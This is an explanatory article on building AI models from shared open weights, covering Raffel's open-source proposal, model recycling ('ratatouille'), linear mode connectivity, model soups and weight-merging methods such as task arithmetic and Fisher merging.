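# Pooling and reusing open model weights as an alternative to proprietary foundation models

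## The case for building models together from shared weights

Pooling and reusing open model weights is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which many people download the same model, train it further for their own purposes, publish the results, and combine one another's results into new models. Its advocates offer it as an alternative to the approach of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where a single firm trains a very large model, keeps it on its own servers and sells access to it. Advocates usually compare model sharing to open-source software. The programming language Python has grown for decades through changes from programmers around the world, and they hope AI models could grow in much the same way.

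The case for building models together from shared weights depends on a technical claim and a political one. The technical claim is that, under some conditions, averaging the weights of two separately trained models can produce a model that works, sometimes better than either. The political claim is that building models this way would reduce a few companies' control over AI and make it more private, easier to inspect and easier to reproduce. An experiment can support the technical claim without supporting the political one.

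### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A neural network takes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, represented as numbers. It multiplies and adds those numbers over many stages to produce an output. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Two networks of identical design can behave quite differently if their weights differ, so for most purposes the file of weights is the model.

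To train a base model, a developer feeds a network an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gives it a task that needs no human labelling. For BERT, a language model from Google, the task was to fill in a missing word in a sentence. After each batch of guesses, the training program measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and shifts all the weights a little in that direction. Repeated many times, this procedure, called gradient descent, produces a model that has learned a good deal about language in general but is not yet specialised for any one job. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford report with over a hundred contributors, introduced the name "foundation model" for such models because others build on them and they are unfinished without that further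 work.

Base models are expensive to train. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family at around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours on specialised chips at early 2024 cloud prices.

Fine-tuning costs much less than training a base model. The developer takes the base model's weights and continues training them on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as legal contracts or X-ray images labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. Since the model starts with general knowledge, it needs far fewer labelled examples than a network that starts from random weights.

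Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so the result is a file as large as the original. With an adapter, the developer leaves the base model unchanged, adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. In LoRA, the common kind of adapter, the addition to a large grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 hold about 65,500 in total, or 0.4 percent as many. The adapter file is easy to share, and anyone who has the base model can attach it.

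Quantisation lowers the cost of running a model. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces that to roughly 35 gigabytes, so the model fits on far cheaper hardware, though it usually loses some accuracy. Fine-tuning, adapting or quantising a model in these ways produces a derivative of it.

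### Proprietary, open-weight and fully open models

All of this requires access to the weights, and developers differ in what they release. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights on its own servers, where customers send inputs and receive outputs. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude work this way. Some developers let customers fine-tune a proprietary model through the same service, but the customer never receives the resulting weights and so can't pool them with anyone else's.

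An open-weight model has weights that people can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi among current examples. The term covers only the weights, so a developer may disclose little about the training data or code, and may attach a licence that restricts the weights' use. Publication is permanent in practice, since a developer cannot recall copies that others have made.

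A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or enough information about the data for someone else to rebuild it. One example is *Olmo 3*, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2025. The release covers each stage of the model's development, and users can trace the model back to its training data. Another is the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights from two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much of the data behind them but not all of it, as Lambert notes. Full openness remains unusual among the better-known releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen of them and found that none provided the information about its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

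### Raffel's proposal

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel gave the fullest early statement of the idea in *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (2021). He began by noting that people had downloaded BERT tens of millions of times, yet nobody was improving it. After a developer releases a base model, everyone uses it unchanged until a different model replaces it. There are many reasons to update a model, such as improving its performance, removing a bias or handling a new kind of problem. Raffel observed that if Python had stayed frozen after its first release, it would still lack support for Unicode, the standard that lets programs handle most of the world's scripts, and thousands of corrections, most of which came from its users.

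Raffel attributes the difference to model builders lacking the tools that programmers have for working together at a distance. So in the blog post he goes through those tools and looks for a counterpart to each. A shorter version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023 as *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*.

| Open-source software | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
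| Patch: one self-contained change to the code | A small change to the weights, such as a new adapter or new values for a small share of them |
| Pull request: a contributor asks the project's maintainers to accept a patch | A contributor submits the changed weights for review |
| Test: automatic checks that the program still works | Measurements of the model's performance on a fixed set of tasks, possibly including checks for bias |
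| Merge: the maintainers combine changes from several people | A calculation that combines several sets of weights, in the simplest case by averaging |
| Fork: dissenters copy the project and develop it separately | The same, with a copy of the weights |
| Version number: a signal of how much has changed | 1.0.1 for changed weights with no significant loss on supported tasks, 1.1.0 for a changed design that keeps most of the weights, 2.0.0 for a replacement |

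Raffel uses an imaginary language model called CLAMP to show how the parts would fit together. A university with little computing power trains it to a reasonable standard and releases version 1.0.0. Two other organisations, unaware of each other, train it further at the same time, and the maintainers merge both updates into version 1.0.1. Someone adds a test for English written by non-native speakers. Another institute then proposes a method for shrinking the model, but the maintainers reject it because the smaller version does worse on that test. Students contribute a way to add more languages, which becomes version 1.1.0. A group wants CLAMP to process computer code, but the maintainers consider this out of scope, so the group creates its own fork. Some years later, a charity pays to train a better design from scratch, which becomes version 2.0.0.

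In this story, the second university has its own cluster, and version 2.0.0 depends on donated computing power. Raffel's scheme spreads the work of improving a model among many people, but somebody still has to pay for the expensive first training run, and for another when the design goes out of date.

Raffel acknowledged the technical obstacles. Gradient descent normally changes every weight at every step, so a "patch" would be as big as the model. Adapters are one way round this, and training only a small subset of the weights is another. Raffel and colleagues had matched the performance of full training while changing as few as 0.5 percent of the weights. Merging contributions is harder. Plain averaging was already a strong method for combining copies of a model trained on several computers, but the quality can drop when each copy has seen a different sort of data, and contributors with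 different interests will usually have different sorts of data.

Testing may be the hardest part of software development to carry over to models. A test can check whether a program meets its specification. For a base model, the natural test is to fine-tune it on dozens of tasks and see how well it does, but each run can take thousands of training steps, so testing every proposed change this way could require too much compute. Even a quick test would leave open what counts as passing. In the 2023 version, Raffel quotes the software researcher Christian Kästner, who says the challenge is to decide whether a model is "acceptable", not whether it is "correct".

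Some of the tools for building models together now exist, but collaboration has been slower to develop. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) describes a version-control system for weights that Raffel and colleagues built. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compares 1.43 million software projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with 1.44 million models on Hugging Face, the largest website hosting models for download. It reports over a hundred times as much interaction around the software as around the models. Of the people who contributed to models, 98.91 percent belonged either to the organisation that published the model or to Hugging Face's staff, so improvements from strangers, as imagined for CLAMP, are still mostly hypothetical.

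### Recycling what people have already made

Many people fine-tune open-weight models and post the results, but they don't send them back to anyone. In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) wrote that the internet was filling up with specialised versions of the same few base models, each isolated from the others, and they regarded this as a missed opportunity. They proposed recycling, which means building a new model from weights that other people fine-tuned for their own purposes. The paper is named after the French dish, a traditional way to use up leftover vegetables.

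Model ratatouille requires much less of contributors than Raffel's plan does. A CLAMP contributor has to know that the project exists, produce an update in the right form and get the maintainers to accept it. Someone whose model is used in a ratatouille only needs to have published it.

In their closing discussion, Ramé and colleagues connect their method to Raffel's broader vision and describe it in terms borrowed from version control. Cloning a model means downloading its weights, committing means fine-tuning it on a contributor's own task, and merging two branches means averaging their weights. They ask whether people could someday build decentralised repositories where a community uses these steps to keep improving an AI system. Because contributors would not need to be in constant contact, volunteers could help with a desktop computer and a single graphics chip.

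They also see a difficulty with quality control. They suggest that the community could score each model on agreed datasets and use the scores to decide which models to merge. But a dishonest contributor could train a bad model on those datasets to make it score well, so they wonder whether a certifying authority should keep the datasets secret. They leave that question open, because such an authority would be a gatekeeper in a scheme meant to do without one.

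Ramé and colleagues make their political claim in the last paragraph. They write that traditional foundation models bring centralisation and monetisation, raise concerns about data privacy, and lack transparency and reproducibility, all of which may make it harder to democratise AI. They see joint work on weights as a move from networks that one company trains and owns to networks that a community builds in the open, and they think this might lead to more responsible and reliable systems.

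None of the paper's experiments tests this. They measure how accurately a recycled and averaged model classifies images that differ in style or setting from the ones it trained on. The team also fine-tuned the recycled models itself, using other datasets from the same benchmark, instead of collecting them from strangers. The paper's discussion presents building models from strangers' work as a hope for the future.

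Five of the six authors listed Meta AI as an affiliation. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA language models the same year, and arguably stood to gain if developers got used to building on downloadable models. This is a reason to check each part of the argument separately, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The five complaints and the proposed remedies

The paper cites Bommasani and Liang (2021) for its list of complaints. Their blog post, *Reflections on Foundation Models*, written by two of the people who worked on the Stanford report, supports only part of that list. It discusses centralisation, how developers gather data and the need for outside inspection, while monetisation and reproducibility are discussed in the much longer report. Neither text is only about proprietary models. Several of the complaints apply to any base model that a great many people depend on, and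 one of the main examples was BERT, whose weights anyone could download.

The first argument for shared weights is that they are supposed to reduce centralisation. Training a foundation model takes so many resources that, according to Bommasani and Liang, most of the research community has no direct part in shaping one. Developers build many applications on the few models that exist, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Shared weights are supposed to help because changing a model takes far fewer resources than creating one. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, whereas people who hold the weights can decide differently for their own copy. *Model Merging* (2026) adds that users can now assemble a custom model on consumer hardware, sometimes without a GPU.

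Ramé and colleagues do not explain exactly what is wrong with monetisation. The closest explanation is a passage on incentives in the Stanford report. Drug companies put little money into malaria because the patients are poor, and Bommasani and colleagues expect technology companies to neglect poor and marginalised people for the same reason. They add that no single company has much to gain from an open, decentralised ecosystem. A group that downloads weights pays for its own computing instead of paying a provider's fee, and can adapt the model to a language that commercial providers ignore. Ramé and colleagues suggest that contributors might still earn something through a system similar to a blockchain.

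The privacy complaint concerns two groups. People who wrote or appear in the training data often never agreed to its use, and Bommasani and Liang call for practices that respect their rights in place of "indiscriminate scraping". People who use a proprietary model have to send their own data, which may be medical or financial, to another company's server. Shared weights clearly help this second group, because they can run and fine-tune the model on their own machines. In the scheme that Ramé and colleagues imagine, contributors would also keep their datasets private and publish only the weights. Both remedies protect only the data that people bring to an existing base model, so they don't help those whose data was already scraped to train it.

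Bommasani and Liang object to developers who build foundations "unchecked and uninspected" and want the wider community to be able to audit those foundations. Outsiders who can only query a model through a server learn a limited amount about why it behaves as it does. With the weights, researchers, auditors and journalists can examine the model's internal workings and test it in ways its developer did not plan for. Kapoor and colleagues caution that although weights make some kinds of inspection possible, they do not show where the data came from, who labelled it and under what conditions, or how much energy the training used.

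The last complaint is that foundation models make research harder to reproduce. During the 2010s it became normal for AI researchers to publish their code and datasets so that others could repeat the work, but Bommasani and colleagues saw foundation models reversing the trend. OpenAI did not release GPT-3 at all, and it withheld the training data for its predecessor, GPT-2. Companies also regularly retire old proprietary models, which leaves other scientists unable to repeat studies that relied on them. A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can still run them years later, even if the developer has retired the model. But rebuilding the model from scratch, to check whether the same training gives the same result, also requires the original data and code.

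## Why separately fine-tuned models can be averaged

Recycling other people's models depends on averaging their weights. To average two models of the same design, a program takes the mean of each pair of corresponding weights, producing one new model the same size as each original. This looks as if it shouldn't work, because the program takes no account of what any weight does.

### Why averaging should fail

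Averaging the weights of several networks does not generally give the same answer as averaging their outputs, because networks are nonlinear. Between stages of multiplication, called layers, they apply a function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". A weight is only useful in combination with the others around it.

A small network shows how badly averaging can go. It takes a number, x, and has two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by an output weight. The network then adds the two results. If the first neuron's weights are both 1 and the second neuron's are both −1, the first passes on positive numbers, the second passes on negative ones, and the network returns x unchanged. Swapping the two neurons gives a network that also returns x, but each of its weights has the opposite sign to the one in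 the same position in the original. Averaging the two networks therefore sets every weight to zero, and the resulting network returns zero for any input.

Large networks have thousands of interchangeable neurons, so two networks trained from different random weights may have matching neurons in different positions. They may also learn different features altogether.

### Linear mode connectivity

To find out whether two models can be combined, researchers test the models that lie between them. If A and B are two sets of weights, then (1 − λ)A + λB is a model for any λ between 0 and 1. It is A when λ is 0, B when λ is 1, and the plain average when λ is 0.5. In the definition that Ramé and colleagues use, linear mode connectivity holds between A and B if, for every λ from 0 to 1,

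acc((1 − λ)A + λB) ≳ (1 − λ) · acc(A) + λ · acc(B)

Here acc is accuracy on test data and ≳ means "at least about". If A classifies 80 percent of test images correctly and B 70 percent, their average has to get about 75 percent or more. An average that scored 76 percent would satisfy the definition but be less accurate than A, so connectivity doesn't guarantee that averaging improves on the better model.

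*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) gave the property its name. They measured the "barrier" between two networks, which is the highest error anywhere on the line between their weights minus the mean error of the two networks, and treated anything under 2 percent as no barrier. In their main experiment, they trained two copies of a network from the same random starting weights on the same images, shuffled and altered differently for each copy. For all but the smallest network, error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had shared a starting point.

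The result changed when they trained the network for a while before copying it. Copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, ended up connected if the network had completed 3 percent of its training before the split. For the larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the figure was 20 percent. The barriers were no different when the team gave copies of two of the smaller networks the full training time after the split, which suggests that the later copies weren't connected just because they had less time to drift apart.

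A base model has already trained well past this early period. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the base for the same task, but clear barriers between two trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes, and their weights stayed closer together. On clip art, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178, against 822 for two trained from random weights. On X-rays the difference was much smaller, 200 against 255, so closeness may not be the whole explanation.

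Researchers often describe this as a landscape, where each location is one setting of all the weights and the height is the error. Training moves the model downhill. The base model is already in a wide valley, or basin, and fine-tuning runs that start there stop at different places on the valley floor, so the error stays low along a straight line between them. Neyshabur and colleagues added that a point between two such solutions may lie closer to the middle of the basin, and that a model there might do better on new data than either of the two.

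### Why it helps if the models differ

The basin picture explains why an average works at all, but it explains less fully why the average would beat the models that went into it. That improvement is usually attributed to the models' errors partly canceling, as errors do when a pollster averages several polls.

Suppose M predictors have errors of equal variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their mean is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, all divided by M²:

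(Mσ² + M(M − 1)rσ²) / M² = σ² · (r + (1 − r)/M)

The average therefore keeps a share r + (1 − r)/M of the original variance. For 20 models, that is 52.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5 and 33.5 percent if it is 0.3. With a correlation of 0.5, the share stays above 50 percent however many models are averaged, so 20 models with a correlation of 0.3 reduce the variance more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.5.

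This formula is exact for averaging predictions, a technique called ensembling, but only approximate for averaging weights. An ensemble of 20 models has to run all 20 on every input, whereas a model with averaged weights takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues proved in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) that the two kinds of average agree up to an error that grows with the square of the largest distance between any model's weights and the mean. Over short distances, a network's output changes almost in proportion to the change in its weights, so the models' deviations from the mean cancel out, but over longer distances they don't. In the team's experiments, the approximation was close, and the weight-averaged model was slightly but consistently more accurate than the ensemble.

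The models therefore need to be reasonably accurate individually, different enough for their errors to cancel, and similar enough for averaging to work. In slides about the ratatouille method, Ramé and colleagues list these as three criteria to trade off against one another.

Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share. In the ColoredMNIST test, the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its correct label during training, but the correlation reverses during testing. Models that learned to rely on colour all made the same mistake, so averaging did not help them. Averaging is more useful when the test images look different from the training images, for example drawings instead of photographs, because the models then tend to disagree.

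### From checkpoints to soups

In the oldest form of weight averaging, the training program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a single run and averages some of them at the end. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites versions from as early as 1988. The method takes little extra compute and often improves accuracy, but checkpoints from one run resemble one another, so their errors are highly correlated.

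Separate runs differ more, and developers usually have plenty of them. It is common to fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the size of each training step, keep the version that scores best and delete the rest. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the versions and called the result a model soup. They tried two main recipes:

- A uniform soup averages every model.
- A greedy soup starts with the most accurate model on a validation set, meaning data held back from training. It then tries adding the others in order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall.

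"Model Soups" tested averaging on 72 versions of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, each fine-tuned on ImageNet. The best single version scored 80.38 percent. The uniform soup of all 72 scored slightly lower, at 79.97 percent, because it included some poor models, while the greedy soup used only five models and reached 81.03 percent. The advantage was larger on five sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches and objects seen from odd angles, where the best single model averaged 47.83 percent, the greedy soup 50.75 percent and the uniform soup 51.45 percent. With a much larger image model, a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 versions reached 90.94 percent on ImageNet, a record at the time. Gains on text classification were smaller, and BERT did not improve on two of the four tasks.

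Averaging can also fail when every model has the same base. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between models fine-tuned with large training steps, which carry a model further from its starting point. The greedy recipe usually left those models out because they were also less accurate.

DiWA, the method in the *Diverse Weight Averaging* paper, came out the same year and uses nearly the same procedure, but for a different reason. Ramé and colleagues varied the settings to make the models disagree, and kept the settings within a moderate range so that the weights stayed connected.

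### Adding models trained for other tasks

In both model soups and DiWA, every run starts from the same base model and trains on the same target task, which limits how different the models can be. Models that other people fine-tuned on other tasks, called auxiliary tasks, could add variety. Researchers tried several ways of using auxiliary tasks before ratatouille.

With inter-training, a developer fine-tunes the base on one auxiliary task and then on the target task. This can help or hurt, depending on the auxiliary task, and the model may lose some of the base's general knowledge. With fusing, the developer averages several auxiliary models and then fine-tunes the average on the target task. Ramé and colleagues argue that this averages too early, because it removes most of the differences between the models before the target task can benefit from them. Ratatouille instead fine-tunes each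 auxiliary model separately on the target task and then averages the results.

| Method | Order of operations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Base → target task, then keep the best run |
| Model soups and DiWA | Base → target task, many times → average |
| Inter-training | Base → one auxiliary task → target task, then keep the best run |
| Fusing | Base → several auxiliary tasks → average → target task |
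| Ratatouille | Base → several auxiliary tasks → target task, once from each → average |

An image classifier has two parts. A large "featurizer" turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns those numbers into a label. Different tasks have different labels, so the final layer has to be replaced whenever the task changes. Ratatouille has five steps:

1. Download a pre-trained featurizer.
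2. Fine-tune a copy of it on each auxiliary task, or download copies that other people have already fine-tuned. The untouched base also counts as one of the starting points.
3. Replace each copy's final layer with a new one for the target task. All the copies get the same new layer, which the developer trains on top of the original base while the featurizer stays fixed.
4. Fine-tune each copy on the target task.
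5. Average the resulting weights.

Because all the runs share the final layer in step 3, fine-tuning distorts the featurizers less, and their weights are more likely to remain connected.

For step 5, Ramé and colleagues use the uniform and greedy recipes from model soups. They write that the greedy recipe includes a model if and only if adding it "lowers" validation accuracy, which is almost certainly a slip, since that would select the harmful models. The greedy recipe in *Model soups* keeps a model when validation accuracy stays the same or rises, and so does the pseudo-code for DiWA, which has the same lead author as ratatouille.

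Ratatouille also makes a stronger assumption about linear mode connectivity than a soup does, because its models begin their target training from featurizers that have already diverged, whereas a soup's models all start from the same one. Ramé and colleagues hypothesize that if two starting points are connected, the models fine-tuned from them should be connected too.

### What the experiment found

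The team tested ratatouille on DomainBed, a benchmark that measures how well image classifiers work on unfamiliar kinds of image. It has five datasets, each divided into domains. OfficeHome, for instance, shows the same everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. A model trains on all but one of a dataset's domains, and its score is its accuracy on the one left out. This is repeated with each domain left out in turn.

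Every method used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and had 20 runs on the target task. When the target was OfficeHome, four of ratatouille's runs started directly from the base and four started from a model fine-tuned on each of the other four datasets. These are the scores, in percent, with the uniform recipe for soups and ratatouille:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
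|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Inter-training | 89.0 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 65.6 |
| Fusing | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 65.8 |
| Model soups | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Ratatouille | 89.5 | 78.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 68.1 |

Ratatouille had the best average score, but most of the improvement comes from averaging models rather than from recycling auxiliary ones. Model soups, which use no auxiliary models, gain 2.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and ratatouille adds another 0.5. That extra gain comes almost entirely from PACS and OfficeHome, where it is 0.8 and 1.0 points. On the other three datasets, the difference between soups and ratatouille is no larger than the variation between repeats of the experiment. Averaging 60 models instead of 20 shrank ratatouille's lead over soups to 0.3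 points.

Extra training doesn't seem to fully explain the gain. When Ramé and colleagues trained the soups for much longer on OfficeHome, ratatouille's lead narrowed but did not disappear. Accuracy also tended to rise as they increased the number of auxiliary tasks from one to five while still averaging 20 models. In another test, they averaged models that came straight from ImageNet with models that had first trained on DomainNet. Accuracy was highest when about half came from each, which fits the idea that the gain comes from variety. The benefits were smaller when the test images were the same kind as the training images.

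But the experiment is limited evidence about a community's models, because the team made all the auxiliary models itself, using one network design, one base and one training procedure. Strangers on a model hub will have used many different settings, including the large training steps that caused barriers for Wortsman and colleagues. The experiment does show that, under good conditions, a model fine-tuned for one image task can help build a model for another.

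### Where connectivity breaks

Ramé and colleagues tested the limits by adding two medical datasets that have little in common with ordinary photographs. RxRx contains microscope images of cells, and Camelyon contains images of tissue. When the target was OfficeHome, even a model first trained on RxRx could be useful in the average. When the target was Camelyon or TerraIncognita, which contains photographs of wild animals, connectivity failed if one of the two models had first trained on RxRx. The team concluded that either the auxiliary task or the target task has to be reasonably similar to what the base model learned from. Connectivity also failed on one of the four domains in VLCS, where no medical images were involved.

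These failures matter for recycling because a developer can't reliably predict them from a model's description. The developer can measure accuracy before and after adding each model, as the greedy recipe does, but only on the data available, and the models that do best there may not be the ones that help on unfamiliar images. On TerraIncognita the greedy recipe scored 49.2 percent, below both the uniform recipe's 51.8 percent and ordinary fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to the greedy recipe selecting only a few models.

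### Models with different bases

All these methods need models with a common base. Two language models from different companies usually have layers of different sizes, so their weights don't pair up. They may also have different tokenisers, the components that cut text into the units a model reads. If two developers separately train models of the same design, a neuron in one network has its counterpart at a different position in the other, as in the two-neuron example.

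In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tried to solve the ordering problem by rearranging one network's neurons before averaging. Rearranging the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network does, as long as the weights connecting them to the next layer move with them. The right arrangement is hard to find because a ResNet-50 has about 10 to the power of 55,109 possible arrangements.

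The fastest of the three methods compares weights. It goes through the networks one layer at a time, finds the pairing of neurons that makes their weights most alike, and repeats this across all the layers until the pairings stop changing. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. The second method pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. The third learns the pairing through training, which works best but takes far more computation.

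Ainsworth and colleagues eliminated the barrier for ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, but only by making the networks many times wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67 percent. They also tested something close to what advocates of shared weights propose, where contributors keep their data private. They split a dataset into two lopsided halves, trained a network on each and merged the results. On the combined data, the merged network had a lower loss than either original, meaning its probabilities were better overall, but it was not more accurate. A single network trained on all the data did better than the merged one. A year later, Ramé and colleagues noted that rearranging neurons might one day remove the need for a shared base, but that it had not yet made any model more accurate.

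Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) later reported a small exception in *BUMP*. They aligned pairs of ResNet-20s, each 16 times the standard width, and mixed their weights in a 90:10 ratio. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so the second network contributes something. But accuracy fell again as the mix approached 50:50, and the effect was negligible in networks of standard width.

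*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) showed that reordering neurons is not enough to align transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's layers pass information along in a shared list of numbers, and rotating the coordinates of that list doesn't change the model's output if every layer rotates with it. Two separately trained transformers can therefore differ by a rotation as well as by the order of their parts. The researchers used training to find the rotation that made the in-between models work best. For small image transformers, the barrier disappeared. For two small language models, it fell from 4.35 to 0.41, compared with 1.58 with reordering alone.

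In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended this to much larger models by adjusting both models instead of fitting one to the other. They tested pairs of separately trained Pythia models, a family of open language models made for research. At a billion weights, the barrier fell from 4.60 to 0.23. This means that perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 26 percent instead of roughly a hundredfold. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for Ai2's OLMo at 7 billion, so size is not the only factor.

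This is a large technical advance that weakens the claim that separately trained models are impossible to average, but it doesn't yet give anyone a reason to average them. A barrier of 0.23 means that at least some of the blends are worse than the models that went into them, and Li and Shen leave practical merging to future work. Their method also requires both models to have compatible designs, dimensions and tokenisers, and finding the alignment takes data and computing power.

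Git Re-Basin combines more than two separately trained models by aligning each one with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that an average of unaligned models may itself be a broken network. The paper proposes merging models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

Other researchers are working on merging models with different shapes. *Transport and Merge* (2026) matches the parts of two language models by how they respond to a small set of example texts, then uses the matches to blend a larger model's weights into a smaller one. It reports consistent improvements in languages with little training data and in specialist subjects. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) more simply pads the smaller model or trims the larger one until their sizes match, then averages them. Such methods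 are still unusual. According to *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026), merging methods overwhelmingly assume the same starting weights and design, and often the same tokeniser.

A related line of work may be more useful to a community that shares weights, because it tries to carry fine-tuning over to a new base model. Normally, when a new base replaces the old one, everyone who fine-tuned the old one has to start again. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) rearranges the changes that fine-tuning made to one base, known as a task vector, to fit a base trained on different data, then adds them to that base. It reports good gains on two language tasks, even with the older Git Re-Basin alignment. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) attempts the same transfer between bases whose layers differ in size, also without fine-tuning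 the new base.

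## Combining models that have learned different skills

Model soups and ratatouille average models that all finished their training on the same task. A model hub user is more likely to find one model that is good at mathematics and another that is good at writing code, and to want both skills in a single model. A plain average can provide this, but it halves the changes each model made to its weights during training, and changes to the same weight in opposite directions also partly cancel. Since 2021, researchers have proposed many ways to reduce these losses. These methods work well on models trained for the purpose, but the gains so far are small on models that strangers have uploaded.

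### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combine skills by adding and subtracting task vectors, the changes that fine-tuning makes to a base model's weights:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. Adding several task vectors to the base gives a new model:

θ(new) = θ(base) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The developer chooses the scale λ by testing different values on validation data. With one task vector and λ = 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. With n task vectors and λ = 1/n, it returns the average of the n fine-tuned models, so averaging is a special case of task arithmetic. A larger λ preserves more of each change.

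Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising car models, satellite images and traffic signs. They then added the task vectors together and measured each combined model's accuracy as a share of the specialists' accuracy. Models built from two task vectors kept 98.9 percent on average. The best model built from all eight kept 91.2 percent, although it was only as large as one specialist. Most of the task vectors were close to orthogonal, or pointing in unrelated directions, so adding one interfered little with another. The main exceptions were vectors for similar tasks, such as two that involved reading digits.

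Subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at that task, which is useful if the task is undesirable. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Task vectors can also help when labelled data is missing. Suppose a developer wants to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones but only has labels for Amazon reviews. They can take the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, add the one for predicting Yelp text and subtract the one for predicting Amazon text. With a mid-sized version of Google's T5 language model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 92.3 to 93.0 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

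### Interference and three ways to reduce it

Merged models usually get worse at each task as the number of tasks grows. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, attribute this to two kinds of interference. The first comes from redundant changes. Fine-tuning changes many weights, but most of the changes hardly matter. When the team kept only the largest 20 percent of each task vector and reset the rest to zero, the models performed about as well as before. But when models are averaged, one model's unimportant change to a weight still dilutes another model's important change. The second kind occurs when two models require opposite changes to the same weight. Reversing the signs of the largest changes badly damaged the models, while reversing the small ones had little effect.

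**Fisher merging** is the oldest of the three methods, and it gives more say to the model that depends most on a given weight. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, start by treating each model's trained weights as an uncertain estimate, with a bell curve around each value. The merged model should use the values that are most probable under all the curves together. For a single weight, that means choosing θ to minimise

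λ₁F₁(θ − θ₁)² + λ₂F₂(θ − θ₂)² + …

where θᵢ is model i's value for the weight, Fᵢ measures how narrow its curve is, and λᵢ is the importance the developer gives to the whole model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average:

θ = (λ₁F₁θ₁ + λ₂F₂θ₂ + …) / (λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + …)

If every F is the same and the models count equally, the merged value is the plain average. Matena and Raffel instead estimate F from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in the weight. They run the model on N examples, calculate the slope of the log-probability of an output with respect to the weight, square it, and average the squares. If one model has a value of 0.8 with F = 9 and an equally important model has −0.4 with F = 1, the merged value is 0.68, compared with a plain average of 0.2.

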